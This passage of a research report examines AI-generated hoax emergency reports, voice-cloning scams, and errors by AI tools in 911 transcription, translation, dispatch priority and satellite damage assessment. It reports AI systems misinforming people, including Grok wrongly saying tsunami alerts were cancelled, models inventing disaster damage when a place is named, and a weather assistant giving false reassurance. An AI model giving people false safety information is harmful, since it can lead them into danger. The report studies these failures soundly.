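| Round Rock and Salem intruder pictures | Police warned the public that pranksters could face charges |
| Lawrence hostage call | Police said many such scams come from overseas and are nearly impossible to trace |
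| Boone County ransom call | No arrest reported |
| Lancaster bridge picture | Police knew of the incident but did not investigate |

One difficulty is that the person who makes the false report may no longer be the one who knows it is false. Police in Round Rock reminded residents that knowingly filing a false report is a crime in Texas. A parent deceived by a teenager's fake picture hasn't done that, and the teenager hasn't called 911. Whether prosecutors can charge the teenager depends on whether the law also covers people who cause a false report. Police in Salem evidently thought theirs did, since they told pranksters to read a Massachusetts law under which a false emergency call can bring up to two and a half years in jail or a $1,000 fine.

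Chinese police have a lighter penalty that they can use more readily. Filing a false police report can lead to five to ten days of detention and, by Zhu's account in October 2025, a fine of up to 500 yuan (about $70). *利用AI编造“高考生跳河轻生”假视频，喻某某被警方依法查处* (张, 2026), a newspaper report about a man in Sichuan who used AI to fake a video of a student's suicide, quotes a legal text that puts the maximum fine at 1,000 yuan. Under the same text, people who spread an invented emergency online or in other media and seriously disrupt public order commit a crime, with a sentence of up to three years, or three to seven years if the consequences are serious. A picture that a husband sends only to his wife may not qualify, even if it leads to a large search.

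Nobody has publicly established who made the Lancaster picture. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a note from the law firm CMS, says that the picture's origin is unverified and that AI is only suspected. The note also raises the question of who should pay for inspections and passenger refunds when a fake closes a line. If nobody finds the culprit, the railway and its passengers bear the cost, and Network Rail said that taxpayers bear part of it.

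### How common are these calls?

No country appears to have a national count of AI-generated hoax calls. The cases show that such calls happen and what they can lead to, but not how often they happen or how fast the number is growing.

Incident databases are a poor way to count these calls. The AI Incident Database records dozens of Dutch call-outs as a single incident, based on one news article, so its number of entries is a poor measure of the number of calls. The OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* lists more than 30 press articles from about a week in October 2025, but many of them cover the same few calls. The OECD monitor's automatic labels are also inconsistent. It classed a BBC article about the police warning in Poole as an incident in which AI had caused harm, but classed a Yahoo article published the same day, about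 police resources diverted by the same kind of prank, as only a risk of harm.

Online popularity is also a poor guide to how many people called the police. Police1 says that a TikTok search for instructions on the prank brought up more than 19.7 million posts, but even if that figure is right, it includes reaction videos. Round Rock reported two calls and Salem three incidents.

Many claims that AI-generated false emergency reports are increasing are based on impressions or on figures about something else. Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* cites futurists who think AI-powered fraud is outpacing police training and laws. It also quotes an Entrust Cybersecurity Institute estimate that a deepfake attack (one using AI-made imitations of real people) took place every five minutes worldwide in 2024. The estimate may be a fair measure of fraud, but few frauds lead to an emergency call.

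Police may well be missing cases of scams that use AI-generated voices. Jake Becchina, a public information officer for the Kansas City police, told Axios that all the phone scams they see could be using AI, but that no victim had reported knowing that a voice was AI-generated. A call-taker who speaks only to the victim has even less evidence than the victim does, because the call-taker never hears the scammer's voice.

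Police may also blame AI when it wasn't involved. The City of Lawrence says that scammers cloned the mother's voice but doesn't explain how investigators established this. The daughter saw her mother's number on the screen, a man told her he had a gun to her mother's head, and she heard a woman in the background. In that situation, many people would mistake a stranger's voice for their mother's.

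## Has generative AI made false reports seen by the public faster or more credible?

Generative AI has made fake disaster pictures much faster to produce and easier to fit to a particular place. On X, misleading posts that use AI get somewhat more attention than other misleading posts. It is less clear whether AI-generated pictures spread faster in a disaster, or are more convincing than an old photograph with a false caption.

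### What AI speeds up

Showing the public a disaster that isn't happening takes a picture, a caption and people who will share them, and AI helps most with the picture. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the image generators available by October 2026. Users describe a scene in ordinary language and then ask for changes until it looks right. Some generators search the web for real landmarks or weather conditions to include, and some keep people and objects consistent across many pictures. One person can therefore produce several matching views of a fire that look like photographs by different witnesses, which a viewer might take for independent confirmation.

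Generative AI saves time for a faker who would otherwise have doctored a photograph, since doing that convincingly took skill and could take hours. It can save little time over putting a false caption on an old photograph, which was always quick. In 2013, somebody added a picture of a running girl to the false story about the Boston Marathon within minutes.

The bigger change is that a fake picture can now match the claim it supports. Someone claiming that Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster had collapsed would probably not have found an old photograph of it in ruins, but could now generate one. Wu and colleagues note that Google withdrew an image-generation tool from Google Earth in 2026 after misleading reconstructions made with it spread. In an early case, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated as breaking news in May 2023 and coincided with a brief dip in the stock market.

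Convincing video came later. Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, was the first big natural disaster after OpenAI released a new version of its video generator Sora, according to PBS's *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media*. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that analyzes online misinformation, said in the same report that people used to be able to spot fakes by unnatural motion, distorted text or missing fingers, but many of these flaws were disappearing.

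AI also makes it easier to post false reports in bulk. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes invented severe-weather alerts on Facebook, each with an AI-generated map of one US state. One map showed what looked like a hurricane over Indiana. The posts follow a formula in which only the state and its main cities change. They warn of flash floods, fallen trees and power cuts, and some add sensible advice, such as avoiding flooded roads. They give no date for the storm, so a page can reuse the same post in any week and it will still look urgent.

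Other pages attach invented pictures to real emergencies. Summers's *Australian news sensationalised with clickbait AI images* describes a Facebook page run from Sri Lanka that poses as an Australian news site and posts several times a day. After a car hit a crowd of rugby league fans in Newcastle in October 2026, the page showed an invented scene. It illustrated a fire in a dilapidated former theater in Melbourne with a picture of a grand building in flames. The page did not always rely on speed. It posted its picture of a fatal army accident three days after the crash.

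AI does much less to speed up the last step, getting people to share the post. A Facebook page could produce an alert for every state in an afternoon, but each alert still depends on Facebook showing it to residents and on residents sharing it.

### Automatic alerts and chatbots

In May 2026, police in Kannapolis, North Carolina, raced to a reported murder in progress. AI-generated posts spread a false crime alert across social media before officers had established that the 911 call was a hoax, according to Hoodline's *AI Hoax Murder Call Sends Kannapolis Cops On Wild Goose Chase* (2026). The article, an AI-assisted rewrite of a Spectrum News report, gives no times and doesn't explain how whoever was behind the posts learned of the call.

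Police radio is one route by which AI could bring false reports to the public faster. Anyone can listen to it in many American towns, and software can turn a dispatcher's words into text and the text into a post without a person reading either. The dispatcher is only passing on a caller's claim, so a post announcing a murder presents an unconfirmed report as fact, and it can go out before officers arrive to check. Neighbors who see the post may then call 911 too, which can make a hoax look confirmed. An automatic alert also makes a hoax call seem official, which is what made the rumor about Sunil Tripathi spread quickly in Boston.

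Police sometimes pass on fakes themselves. The AI Incident Database's *Emergency responders* page reports that an apparently AI-generated picture led police in Santa Ana, California, to issue an alert about a venomous viper that didn't exist and search for it. Kannapolis police advise residents to check official channels before sharing a crime alert. This is generally good advice, but in Santa Ana, checking official channels would have seemed to confirm the false report.

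People can also get false reports by asking a chatbot. During tsunami alerts in July 2025, AI-generated videos appeared within minutes, and Grok, the chatbot built into X, wrongly told users that alerts had been cancelled, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (2025). This mistake is potentially more dangerous than identifying a fake picture of a wave as real, because someone who believes it may go back to the beach.

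Chatbot answers also appear in corrections. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined more than 150,000 pairs of posts and Community Notes about misleading images and videos on X. Of the image notes that mentioned a specific AI system, 46.8% mentioned Grok. Many of these mentions were in links, such as a link to an answer Grok had given on X. A note could therefore cite a chatbot's mistake as evidence, unless raters caught it.

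### Do AI-made falsehoods spread faster?

Two large studies of X show that AI-made falsehoods attract more engagement, but neither measures how fast they spread in a disaster. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) compared 82,076 misleading posts on all subjects from January 2023 to January 2025, each with a Community Note that users had rated helpful. The researchers used a language model to read the notes and counted a post as AI-generated if a note identified it as such.

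They then estimated how AI use was associated with the number of reposts, controlling for the topic, the author's followers, the type of media and other differences. The coefficient for AI was 0.148 on a logarithmic scale, which means the AI posts received roughly 15.9% more reposts than comparable posts (e^0.148 ≈ 1.159).

Including any image or video made more difference. In the same analysis, misleading posts with an image received 30% more reposts than those without media, and those with a video received 46% more. Someone could therefore get much of the benefit by using a suitable old photograph instead of AI.

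Chrysidis and colleagues, whose data run to January 2026, looked at the most popular posts instead. They called a post viral if its total of reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for its month and type of media. For each category of misleading content c and month m, they calculated

V(c, m) = P(c | viral, m) / P(c | m)

V is a category's share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts in the collection. If AI made 16% of a month's misleading images but 25% of the viral ones, V would be 25/16, or about 1.56, which is also the study's average for AI images.

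| Misleading content | Share of images | Average V, images | Share of videos | Average V, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic, in a misleading context | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |

AI-made posts were overrepresented among viral posts, but part of their popularity came from likes, which mainly signal approval. Miscaptioned posts drew relatively more replies and reposts, and reposts send a false report directly to new readers.

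Neither team timed the reposts, so the number of reposts doesn't show how fast a post spread. A post with 1,000 reposts may have collected them in an hour or over a week. Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, used the time to an image's first repost, along with other features, to predict which images would spread. But they studied five politically diverse communities on Reddit, not disasters.

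The effect in an emergency could be larger or smaller than on X as a whole. Drolsbach and colleagues found that 19% of the AI posts were about entertainment, compared with 10% of the others. People may share a funny fake for different reasons than they would share a fake picture of a burning hospital. But a fake flood picture may have no real pictures to compete with until someone photographs the flood.

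Corrections seem to come later for AI-made images and videos than for miscaptioned ones. The median time to a first Community Note was 11.7 hours for AI-made images and 9.4 hours for miscaptioned images. For videos, the figures were 11.3 and 9.1 hours. One possible reason is that accounts that posted AI-made falsehoods had fewer followers on average, so fewer people may have seen their posts early on. Once somebody had written a note, raters were more likely to agree on it if the post was AI-made.

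The extra two hours matter less than they seem to, because notes usually come too late for an emergency anyway.

### What share is AI-made?

Most of the misleading pictures and videos that Community Notes writers flag are still old and mislabeled material, as the table shows. But the AI share is growing, and notes about AI videos surged after the releases of Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1. The overall shares since 2021 therefore probably understate how common AI fakes had become by the end of the study.

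The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has seen a similar rise. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) reports that confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of the charity's fact checks published between January 2025 and March 2026. A year earlier, the figure would have been 8%.

AI involvement was only suspected in many of these cases. Fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in 33 of the study's 112 cases and almost certain in 13. In the rest, they used weaker words, such as "likely" or "possible", or didn't assess the question directly. Counting only those 46 certain or almost certain cases would put AI's share of Full Fact's output closer to 10% than 24%. Fact-checkers also choose claims that are popular or potentially harmful, so their output isn't a random sample of what people see.

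Fifteen of the 112 AI fakes, or 13%, concerned accidents, disasters or emergencies. To work out what share of disaster fakes use AI, one would also need to know how many false disaster reports Full Fact checked that didn't involve AI.

The X figures also cover all subjects, and disasters could differ in either direction. Floods and fires look much the same from year to year, so old footage is easy to reuse. But they are also easy to generate, and viewers who don't know the place can't tell whether a street looks right. The best guess is that old footage is still more common than AI-generated footage in disasters too, but by a shrinking margin.

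All these counts depend on people spotting fakes. They omit any fake convincing enough that nobody questions it, and they may include genuine videos that note writers wrongly call AI-generated.

### Do people believe the pictures?

The clearest experimental result is that people believe realistic AI pictures more than unrealistic ones. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025) reports an experiment in which 212 people in the United States saw 40 headlines with pictures. Half the headlines were false and had AI-generated images, and half were true and had real photographs. They covered animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena.

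Participants rated how realistic each picture looked and how strongly it supported its headline, then rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10. For false headlines, each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 more points of belief, and each extra point of support with 0.29 more. Average belief was 4.14 for false headlines and 4.81 for true ones, so participants distinguished between them only slightly.

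A plain statement that a headline was false then cut average belief in the false headlines to 2.13. This correction worked about as well for realistic pictures as for unrealistic ones. The result is encouraging, but everyone in the experiment had to read the correction.

The experiment doesn't establish that AI makes false reports more credible. It had no group that saw the same false headlines with old photographs or without pictures. Realism also varied naturally among the pictures, so the more realistic ones may have accompanied headlines that were more plausible anyway.

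*Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI* reports a second experiment, with 292 participants in the UK, which also found that people more often judged realistic-looking AI images to be authentic, though they were less confident when they did so. People who are unsure about a picture may still act on it if it appears to show a fire two streets away. The experiment found no significant effect of how emotional the picture was.

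Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, compared AI-generated images with older kinds of falsehood. They showed 982 people in the United States false claims about the disappearance of flight MH370 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, either as text, with AI-generated still images, or with real videos taken out of context. Pictures and videos didn't consistently persuade people more than text, although people found the real video about Ukraine more credible and engaging.

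Neither subject closely resembles a flood in the viewer's own town. MH370 disappeared in 2014, and most Americans already had views about Ukraine. Even so, the result is evidence that an AI picture doesn't automatically make a false claim more convincing.

Disaster pictures can also affect people who don't believe they are real. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 people in the United States. In the largest, some participants read only an appeal for climate action, and others read it with a realistic AI-generated picture of a flood, wildfire or hurricane. Of the roughly 500 who saw a picture without a label, 148 took it for a photograph.

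The pictures raised fear, sadness and similar emotions by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. The increase was nearly the same whether people thought the picture was a photograph, suspected AI or were unsure, or read a label saying that AI had created it. A frightening fake could therefore upset residents even if they know it is fake, though the experiment didn't test whether people would share it or flee.

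Labels and notes on AI pictures may work about equally well. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, compared AI labels, fact-check labels and community notes in an experiment with 1,018 people in the Netherlands. They found no significant overall difference between the three. Community notes worked best on pictures about immigration, but not on those about climate change.

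These experiments may understate the problem in late 2026. Bünzli and Eppler say that their pictures looked stylized and may no longer seem fully photorealistic. If realism increases belief, as Guo and colleagues found, newer generators should produce more convincing fakes. But more people now know that a perfect-looking picture may be artificial.

### How much has changed?

Some of the most widely seen false claims about disasters don't rely on synthetic media. During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones claimed on X that FEMA was confiscating food and that the fires were part of a globalist plot. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the posts received 408 million views, more than the information from ten key emergency response outlets on the platform. View counts don't measure how many people believed the claims,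 but image generators can't provide an audience that large.

The platforms helped to create such audiences. The Star's *Extreme weather misinformation 'putting lives at risk,' study warns* (2025) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analyzed 100 viral posts on each of three leading platforms during recent disasters. The group concluded that the platforms' algorithms amplified conspiracy theorists and sidelined life-saving information. On this view, how realistic an image looks matters less than who posts it and how the platform ranks it.

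Hurricane Helene in 2024 is a good test because it produced both kinds of falsehood. Apparently AI-generated pictures showed animals stranded on rooftops and political figures in floodwater. According to the AI Incident Database, these reportedly hindered the response, but so did power cuts and failed communications, and the database's summary doesn't separate their effects. False claims about FEMA payments were also widespread. They probably did more damage, because they could put survivors off applying for aid, as on Maui, while someone who believes a fake picture of a stranded animal may only share it.

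Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI fakes in general. They judged that 66 of the 112 cases had little or no potential to cause specific harm, for example because the subject was trivial or too few people believed the claim. The other 46 cases did have the potential to cause specific harm.

The opposite view is that AI puts more strain on emergency services even if each fake is no more persuasive than before. York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies* (2025), by researchers in emergency management, argues that these falsehoods cause harm by disrupting disaster response. An information officer who can debunk one false flood picture may not be able to debunk thirty, each showing a different street.

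The best argument that AI changes a great deal rests on the volume and local detail of fakes, not on extra credibility. There is good evidence that the number of fakes has grown, but the evidence that they have slowed responses to disasters consists mostly of individual cases and expert opinion. For now, it seems right to treat AI as a serious addition to the older problem of miscaptioned photographs and rumors about aid, which agencies still need to address.

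### Real suffering dismissed as fake

AI can also make people disbelieve a real disaster. In early November 2026, heavy rain flooded thousands of tents in Gaza, and a collapsing sand dune killed three children and their pregnant mother. An AI-generated picture then appeared on Facebook showing film crews around an artificial pool with children in it, as though the media had staged the flooding. In *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship*, Driver traced the picture to an account based in Israel, which had posted it on November 14 with a label saying it was AI-generated.

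Two days later, another post presented the picture as a reason not to trust the mainstream media and added, "It's been verified as genuine and not AI." An invisible watermark showed that someone had made or edited the image with OpenAI's software. The image also contained a visible mistake, since the screen of a camera in the foreground showed a different scene from the one it was supposedly filming.

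The first account had disclosed the use of AI, but reshared copies didn't carry the disclosure. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes the same problem with an AI clip of an explosion that imitated a witness's phone footage. The YouTube version was correctly labeled, but users later reshared the clip on TikTok and elsewhere as real footage from Iran.

A fake picture of a real disaster can make people doubt that the disaster happened. For example, someone who notices the garbled writing on the police cordon in the Sri Lankan page's picture of the Newcastle crash might conclude that there was no crash.

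General warnings about AI can add to the doubt. Dobber, of the University of Amsterdam, tested this in an online experiment with 897 Canadian adults. Some watched videos explaining how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to create political disinformation or art. The videos made viewers more likely to classify online news as false.

Suspicion can do harm when it falls equally on true and false reports. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose residents see 80 true reports and 20 false ones during a storm, and believe 90% of the true reports and 60% of the false ones. If a warning about AI lowers both figures by 15 percentage points, residents will believe 3 fewer false reports but also 12 fewer true ones.

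| | True reports believed | False reports believed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| After the warning | 60 of 80 | 9 of 20 |

The warning stops residents from believing 3 false reports, but it also makes them reject 12 true ones, any of which could be an evacuation order. It would work better if most of the reports were false, or if it taught people to tell true reports from false ones.

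Emergency agencies can also cause this distrust by using AI-generated pictures. In Bünzli and Eppler's experiment, trust in the sender fell by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale when people suspected that a picture was AI-generated, and by about the same amount when it was labelled as AI-generated. The experiment tested climate appeals rather than evacuation orders, but an agency that illustrates a real flood warning with an AI-generated picture is needlessly risking the public's trust.

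Automated moderation can reject genuine emergency information, just as a suspicious reader can. During California's 2024 wildfire season, Facebook's system wrongly removed dozens of such posts as spam, according to the AI Incident Database. Some came from official sources, including the state fire agency and the US Forest Service. Facebook acknowledged the problem only after journalists asked about it.

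## How do AI tools used by emergency services produce false reports?

An AI tool can turn a true report into a false one by mistranscribing a word, mistranslating a message, assigning the wrong priority, or describing damage that a picture doesn't show.

Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals. The respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Errors in a transcript or translation can still affect whom a center sends, because people use them to make that decision.

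### Transcribing calls

Speech-recognition software often replaces a word with one that sounds similar. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, tested an advanced open-source system on thirteen men with non-standard British accents. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most were substitutions, often of verbs or proper nouns, and most substitutions changed the meaning. Many made no sense, which might alert a reader. Plausible mistakes are more dangerous because they are harder to notice. For example, if the software transcribes "he's leaving" as "he's bleeding", the record falsely reports an injury.

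Emergency calls are harder to transcribe than most speech. *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* lists sirens, crowds, echoing stairwells and interruptions among the difficulties of transcribing ambulance crews' speech. *TRIDENT* (2025) adds that Caribbean English speakers under acute stress tend to shift toward creole, which the software handles worst, so transcripts may become less reliable as callers become more frightened.

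Speech recognition software also gets short words wrong. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of research on medical records, found persistent errors in negation, measurements, drug names, and left and right. It cites an evaluation in which software got about 7.4% of words wrong, compared with 0.4% for professional transcribers. If errors were equally likely for every word, a five-word address would contain at least one mistake 32% of the time with the software and 2% of the time with the professionals. The software's real error rate for addresses could be higher because it has more trouble with proper nouns.

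A speech-to-text model's overall error rate can also hide important mistakes, such as getting a patient's symptoms wrong. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) tested twelve models on 480 recordings of conversations between bystanders and emergency medical technicians. It concluded that accuracy over a whole conversation was not enough to judge whether the symptoms were transcribed correctly.

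The call-taker can hear the caller and may notice errors in the transcript, but a dispatcher or crew who only read it are more likely to miss them.

### Translating texts to 911

A call-taker who doesn't know the caller's language can't catch mistakes this way. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, studied a text-to-911 service in Ohio that advertised automatic translation in 55 languages. Downing, a social worker, wanted to know what to tell her immigrant clients about it. In September 2025 she and Court visited the 911 center with two colleagues, who tried texting in Arabic and Nepali.

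The only Arabic the system supported was Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in text messages. It recognized Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The Nepali-speaking colleague wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

The dispatcher sees the original message beside the translation but usually can't read the original. The person texting can't see the translation or which language the system has detected, and nobody tells them that software is translating. Suppose a woman writes that her brother has taken too many pills, and the translation leaves out "too many". The dispatcher reads a fluent sentence about a man taking his medicine, and the woman can't correct the mistake because she doesn't see it.

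The software supplier had given the center's staff no evaluation data. The tool was meant to shorten response times, but nobody measured whether it did, and no human translator checked the messages, even afterwards. The center had no error rate for the tool, and two people testing one system can't establish one.

Court and colleagues want the service to tell people that it uses machine translation. They acknowledge that long disclaimers could slow an emergency response and that researchers should test this. One short line naming the detected language would probably take little time and let some people notice a mistake.

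The center already had human interpreters for voice calls, and used them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. An interpreter is the better option for anyone who can speak safely, and dispatchers learn to ask people who text whether they can call. The translation tool is most valuable for people who can't speak safely, such as someone hiding from an attacker.

### Deciding how urgent a call is

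AI can also suggest a call's priority. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested eleven language models on fifteen pairs of invented 911 calls. The calls in each pair described the same incident but differed in one detail. In some pairs, one call mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In others, one call described the suspect as a Black man, or a person's sex differed between the calls. The models assigned each call one of five police priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialized one. Repeating each call 30 times in each language, English and Mandarin, gave 19,800 answers.

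The detail made almost no difference in the six scenarios where the caller described violence in progress, with an average shift of 0.015 of a priority level. In the other nine, where the correct priority was less clear, the average shift was 0.207, roughly the same as moving one call in five by a full level. Every shift of half a level or more occurred in these nine scenarios.

The bias sometimes ran in an unexpected direction. On average, the models rated an abandoned bag in a subway station as more urgent if the man who left it seemed to be Muslim, but they rated a man loitering near a monument as less urgent if he seemed to be Muslim. In English, they rated a call from someone who had been followed home as less urgent when the follower was a Black man. The models were instructed to consider only the incident, so if they gave two identical incidents different priorities, at least one priority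 was wrong.

People also struggle with vague calls. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 calls to the police in which people correctly classified 93% of incidents in progress and 83% of the rest. But the audit did not test human call-takers on its invented calls, so it doesn't show whether the models are more biased than the people they would assist. It also used models, such as GPT-5.2, that have since been superseded.

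Seattle's Fire Department has used AI on live 911 medical calls since 2023, although a city technology officer had warned in a 2019 memo of bias based on accents, disabilities and race. The officer had also recommended a plan for telling the public about the project, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). Experts want the department to suspend the tool until it completes a public evaluation, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). This is evidence of poor oversight, but it doesn't show that the tool made any particular mistake.

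In New Orleans, AI screens some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). This could spare call-takers from answering repeated calls about the same crash. But if such a tool mistook a report of a second crash on the same road for a duplicate, it would miss an emergency.

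### Reading satellite images

After a disaster, analysts compare satellite images to find damaged buildings, which takes time and training. Developers are building systems that let responders use ordinary language to ask an AI model about an image. Responders will often mention where the image was taken so that the model can account for local buildings and terrain.

Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, found that naming a place in the prompt can make a model report damage that isn't there. They tested 27 models on 240 pairs of images from 43 disasters. Each pair had one image from before the disaster, with every building intact, and one from afterwards, with damaged buildings. The models were asked whether an image showed disaster damage. For the same image and question, the researchers changed only whether a sentence beforehand named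 a place, and that sentence never mentioned a disaster.

| Place named | False alarms on intact buildings | Detection of real damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place in the image | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A control place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

The false alarm rate rose in 24 of the 27 models when the request named the real place. For the port of Beirut, the site of an enormous explosion in 2020, it rose by 25.9 percentage points.

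If 100 of 1,000 neighborhoods were damaged, at these rates naming the place where the disaster happened would help the models find about 4 more of the damaged neighborhoods but add about 47 false alarms. Naming a control place instead of no place would prevent about 44 false alarms but cause the models to miss 14 more damaged neighborhoods. The place name makes the models more or less likely to report damage, but not better at recognizing it.

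The control names did not match the images, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that models would overlook damage in a little-known town when given its real name.

When AI models were given images of intact areas taken after a disaster, naming the place raised false alarms by 5.6 points. When the models were also given the earlier image, which should have made it easier to tell that nothing had changed, the increase was 16.9 points and appeared in all 27 models. Rapid damage mapping normally uses such before-and-after pairs.

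The place name also affected simulated rescue decisions. In one test, models chose whether to send their only search-and-rescue team to an intact site or a damaged one. They chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the disaster's place name and the damaged site had a control name than when the names were swapped. In another test, models decided what to send to a single site, and they sent a team to intact sites 7.8 points more often when the site had the disaster's place name than when it had a control name.

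### Why a place name has this effect

Chen and colleagues propose that the place name activates what the model learned from text about a past disaster, and that this knowledge competes with the image. Adding the disaster's date to the place name raised the false alarm rate to 21.6%. With both the name and date, models even reported damage in 9.2% of their answers about a plain grey image, compared with 0.8% without that combination.

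The effect was generally larger for disasters that the models knew more about. The researchers also tested each model on whichever of four disasters from 2025 and 2026 it didn't recognize. Naming the places and dates of these disasters did not increase false alarms in the 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download (5.9% without the places and dates, 3.6% with them). Adding the places and dates of famous disasters to the same images raised the rate to 23.7%.

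The team also examined the internal states of ten open-weight models. Using these states, simple classifiers could distinguish damaged from intact areas equally well whether or not the request included the place and date, so adding those details had not erased the information from the image. In the nine models where the place and date had increased false alarms, the researchers then blocked the rest of the request from drawing on those words. False alarms fell from 32.8% to 11.3%, slightly below the 13.6% without any place or date.

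This is strong evidence that the explanation holds for open-weight models. The researchers couldn't inspect proprietary models in the same way, and they didn't alter the information any model had about a disaster, which would have been a more direct test.

Leaving out the location's name doesn't fully solve the problem, because models can guess the location. Open-weight models were tested on images of undamaged neighborhoods in countries without recent major conflict. They reported damage in 19.3% of cases when they had guessed that the image came from a conflict-affected country, and in 6.9% when they hadn't. The conflict-affected country they wrongly guessed most often was Ukraine.

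### What the safeguards cost

Chen and colleagues tested common safeguards on requests that gave both a place and a date. Without a safeguard, such requests raised the false alarm rate by 14.5 percentage points.

| Safeguard | Remaining increase in false alarms | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to rely only on the image | 3.3 points | Detection of real damage fell by 21.3 points |
| Withhold damage reports with stated confidence below 95 out of 100 | 4.0 points | Detection fell by 20.8 points, and 26.2% of cases had no answer |
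| Accept an answer only if five attempts agree | 13.0 points | 17.3% of cases had no answer |
| Take a majority vote of all 27 models | 12.3 points | Most of the effect remained |
| Withhold answers that change when the place and date are added | None, by design | 16.5% of cases had no answer |
| Supply an estimate from SKAI, a damage-detection tool | 8.2 points | More than half of the effect remained |
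| Supply the true share of damaged buildings | 6.6 points | Nobody has this figure in a real disaster |

Letting the model answer "unsure" reduced detection by 20.0 points, and asking it to criticize its own answer reduced detection by 14.6 points. Training on satellite images did not reliably fix the problem either. GeoChat, a model trained this way, showed six times the effect of its base model.

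Taking a majority vote among the models failed because they tended to make the same mistakes. An agency that checks an image with a second model therefore doesn't get independent confirmation, since both models may have been trained on data about the same disaster.

Of these options, withholding answers that change looks best for an agency whose analysts could examine the unanswered sixth of cases. Giving the model coordinates instead of a name might also help. Coordinates alone raised false alarms by less than 2 points, although Chen and colleagues did not test them as a safeguard.

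The rescue decisions were simulated, and no analyst could overrule the model. The researchers also set the models' reasoning to low or off where they could. More reasoning might help, but having the models describe the visible damage first reduced the effect by only 5.0 points.

### Writing alerts

In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. The graphic was inaccurate, and he published it. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) cites Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, whom a meteorologist had called about the graphic. Myers said the manager had wanted people to focus on the risk in his county, and that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do".

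The manager could have made this mistake without being careless. He asked for a picture of a danger and may not have had the expertise to see what was wrong with the one he got. Bittle reports that most emergency agencies don't let employees use generative AI, but that Myers and most other experts think its use is already widespread. A ban that staff ignore may be worse than a rule requiring a meteorologist's approval, because the ban gives them a reason to hide their use of AI.

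*CrisiText* (2025) describes a collection of 100,000 AI-written warnings intended for training other models. The instructions called for no more than 300 characters, simple language, a clear location and threat, and no speculation. Following these rules would improve many alerts written by emergency managers, many of whom use jargon or leave out information that the public needs. But the model wrote each warning from a list of events, and if an event on such a list is false, the alert will be false even if it is well written.

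A weather assistant can also give false reassurance when it can't access weather alerts. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested Stormwise, an assistant for the public that uses a Claude model, by replaying real alerts from the US National Weather Service. When the assistant had access to the alerts, it never wrongly told users that there was no danger. Without them, 37.7% of its answers were falsely reassuring. Instructing it to say that it couldn't see alerts didn't reduce this rate.

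Whether the assistant raised false alarms depended on its instructions. With a neutral prompt and access to alerts, it raised some degree of alarm in 28 of 32 cases where no alert was active, but it raised none with its normal prompt, which told it not to invent urgency. An agency could therefore cause false alarms by changing a few lines of the prompt, even if its weather data is correct.

Fadurudeen also found a simpler fault. Stormwise had no filter to exclude routine test messages, and all ten tsunami warnings in an early version of the test data were such messages. It could have presented a test as a real warning, much as Hawaii's emergency agency did with a drill in 2018. The study was small, and Fadurudeen both built the system and rated its answers, but those ratings don't affect the finding that the filter was missing.

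### How an error stays in the record

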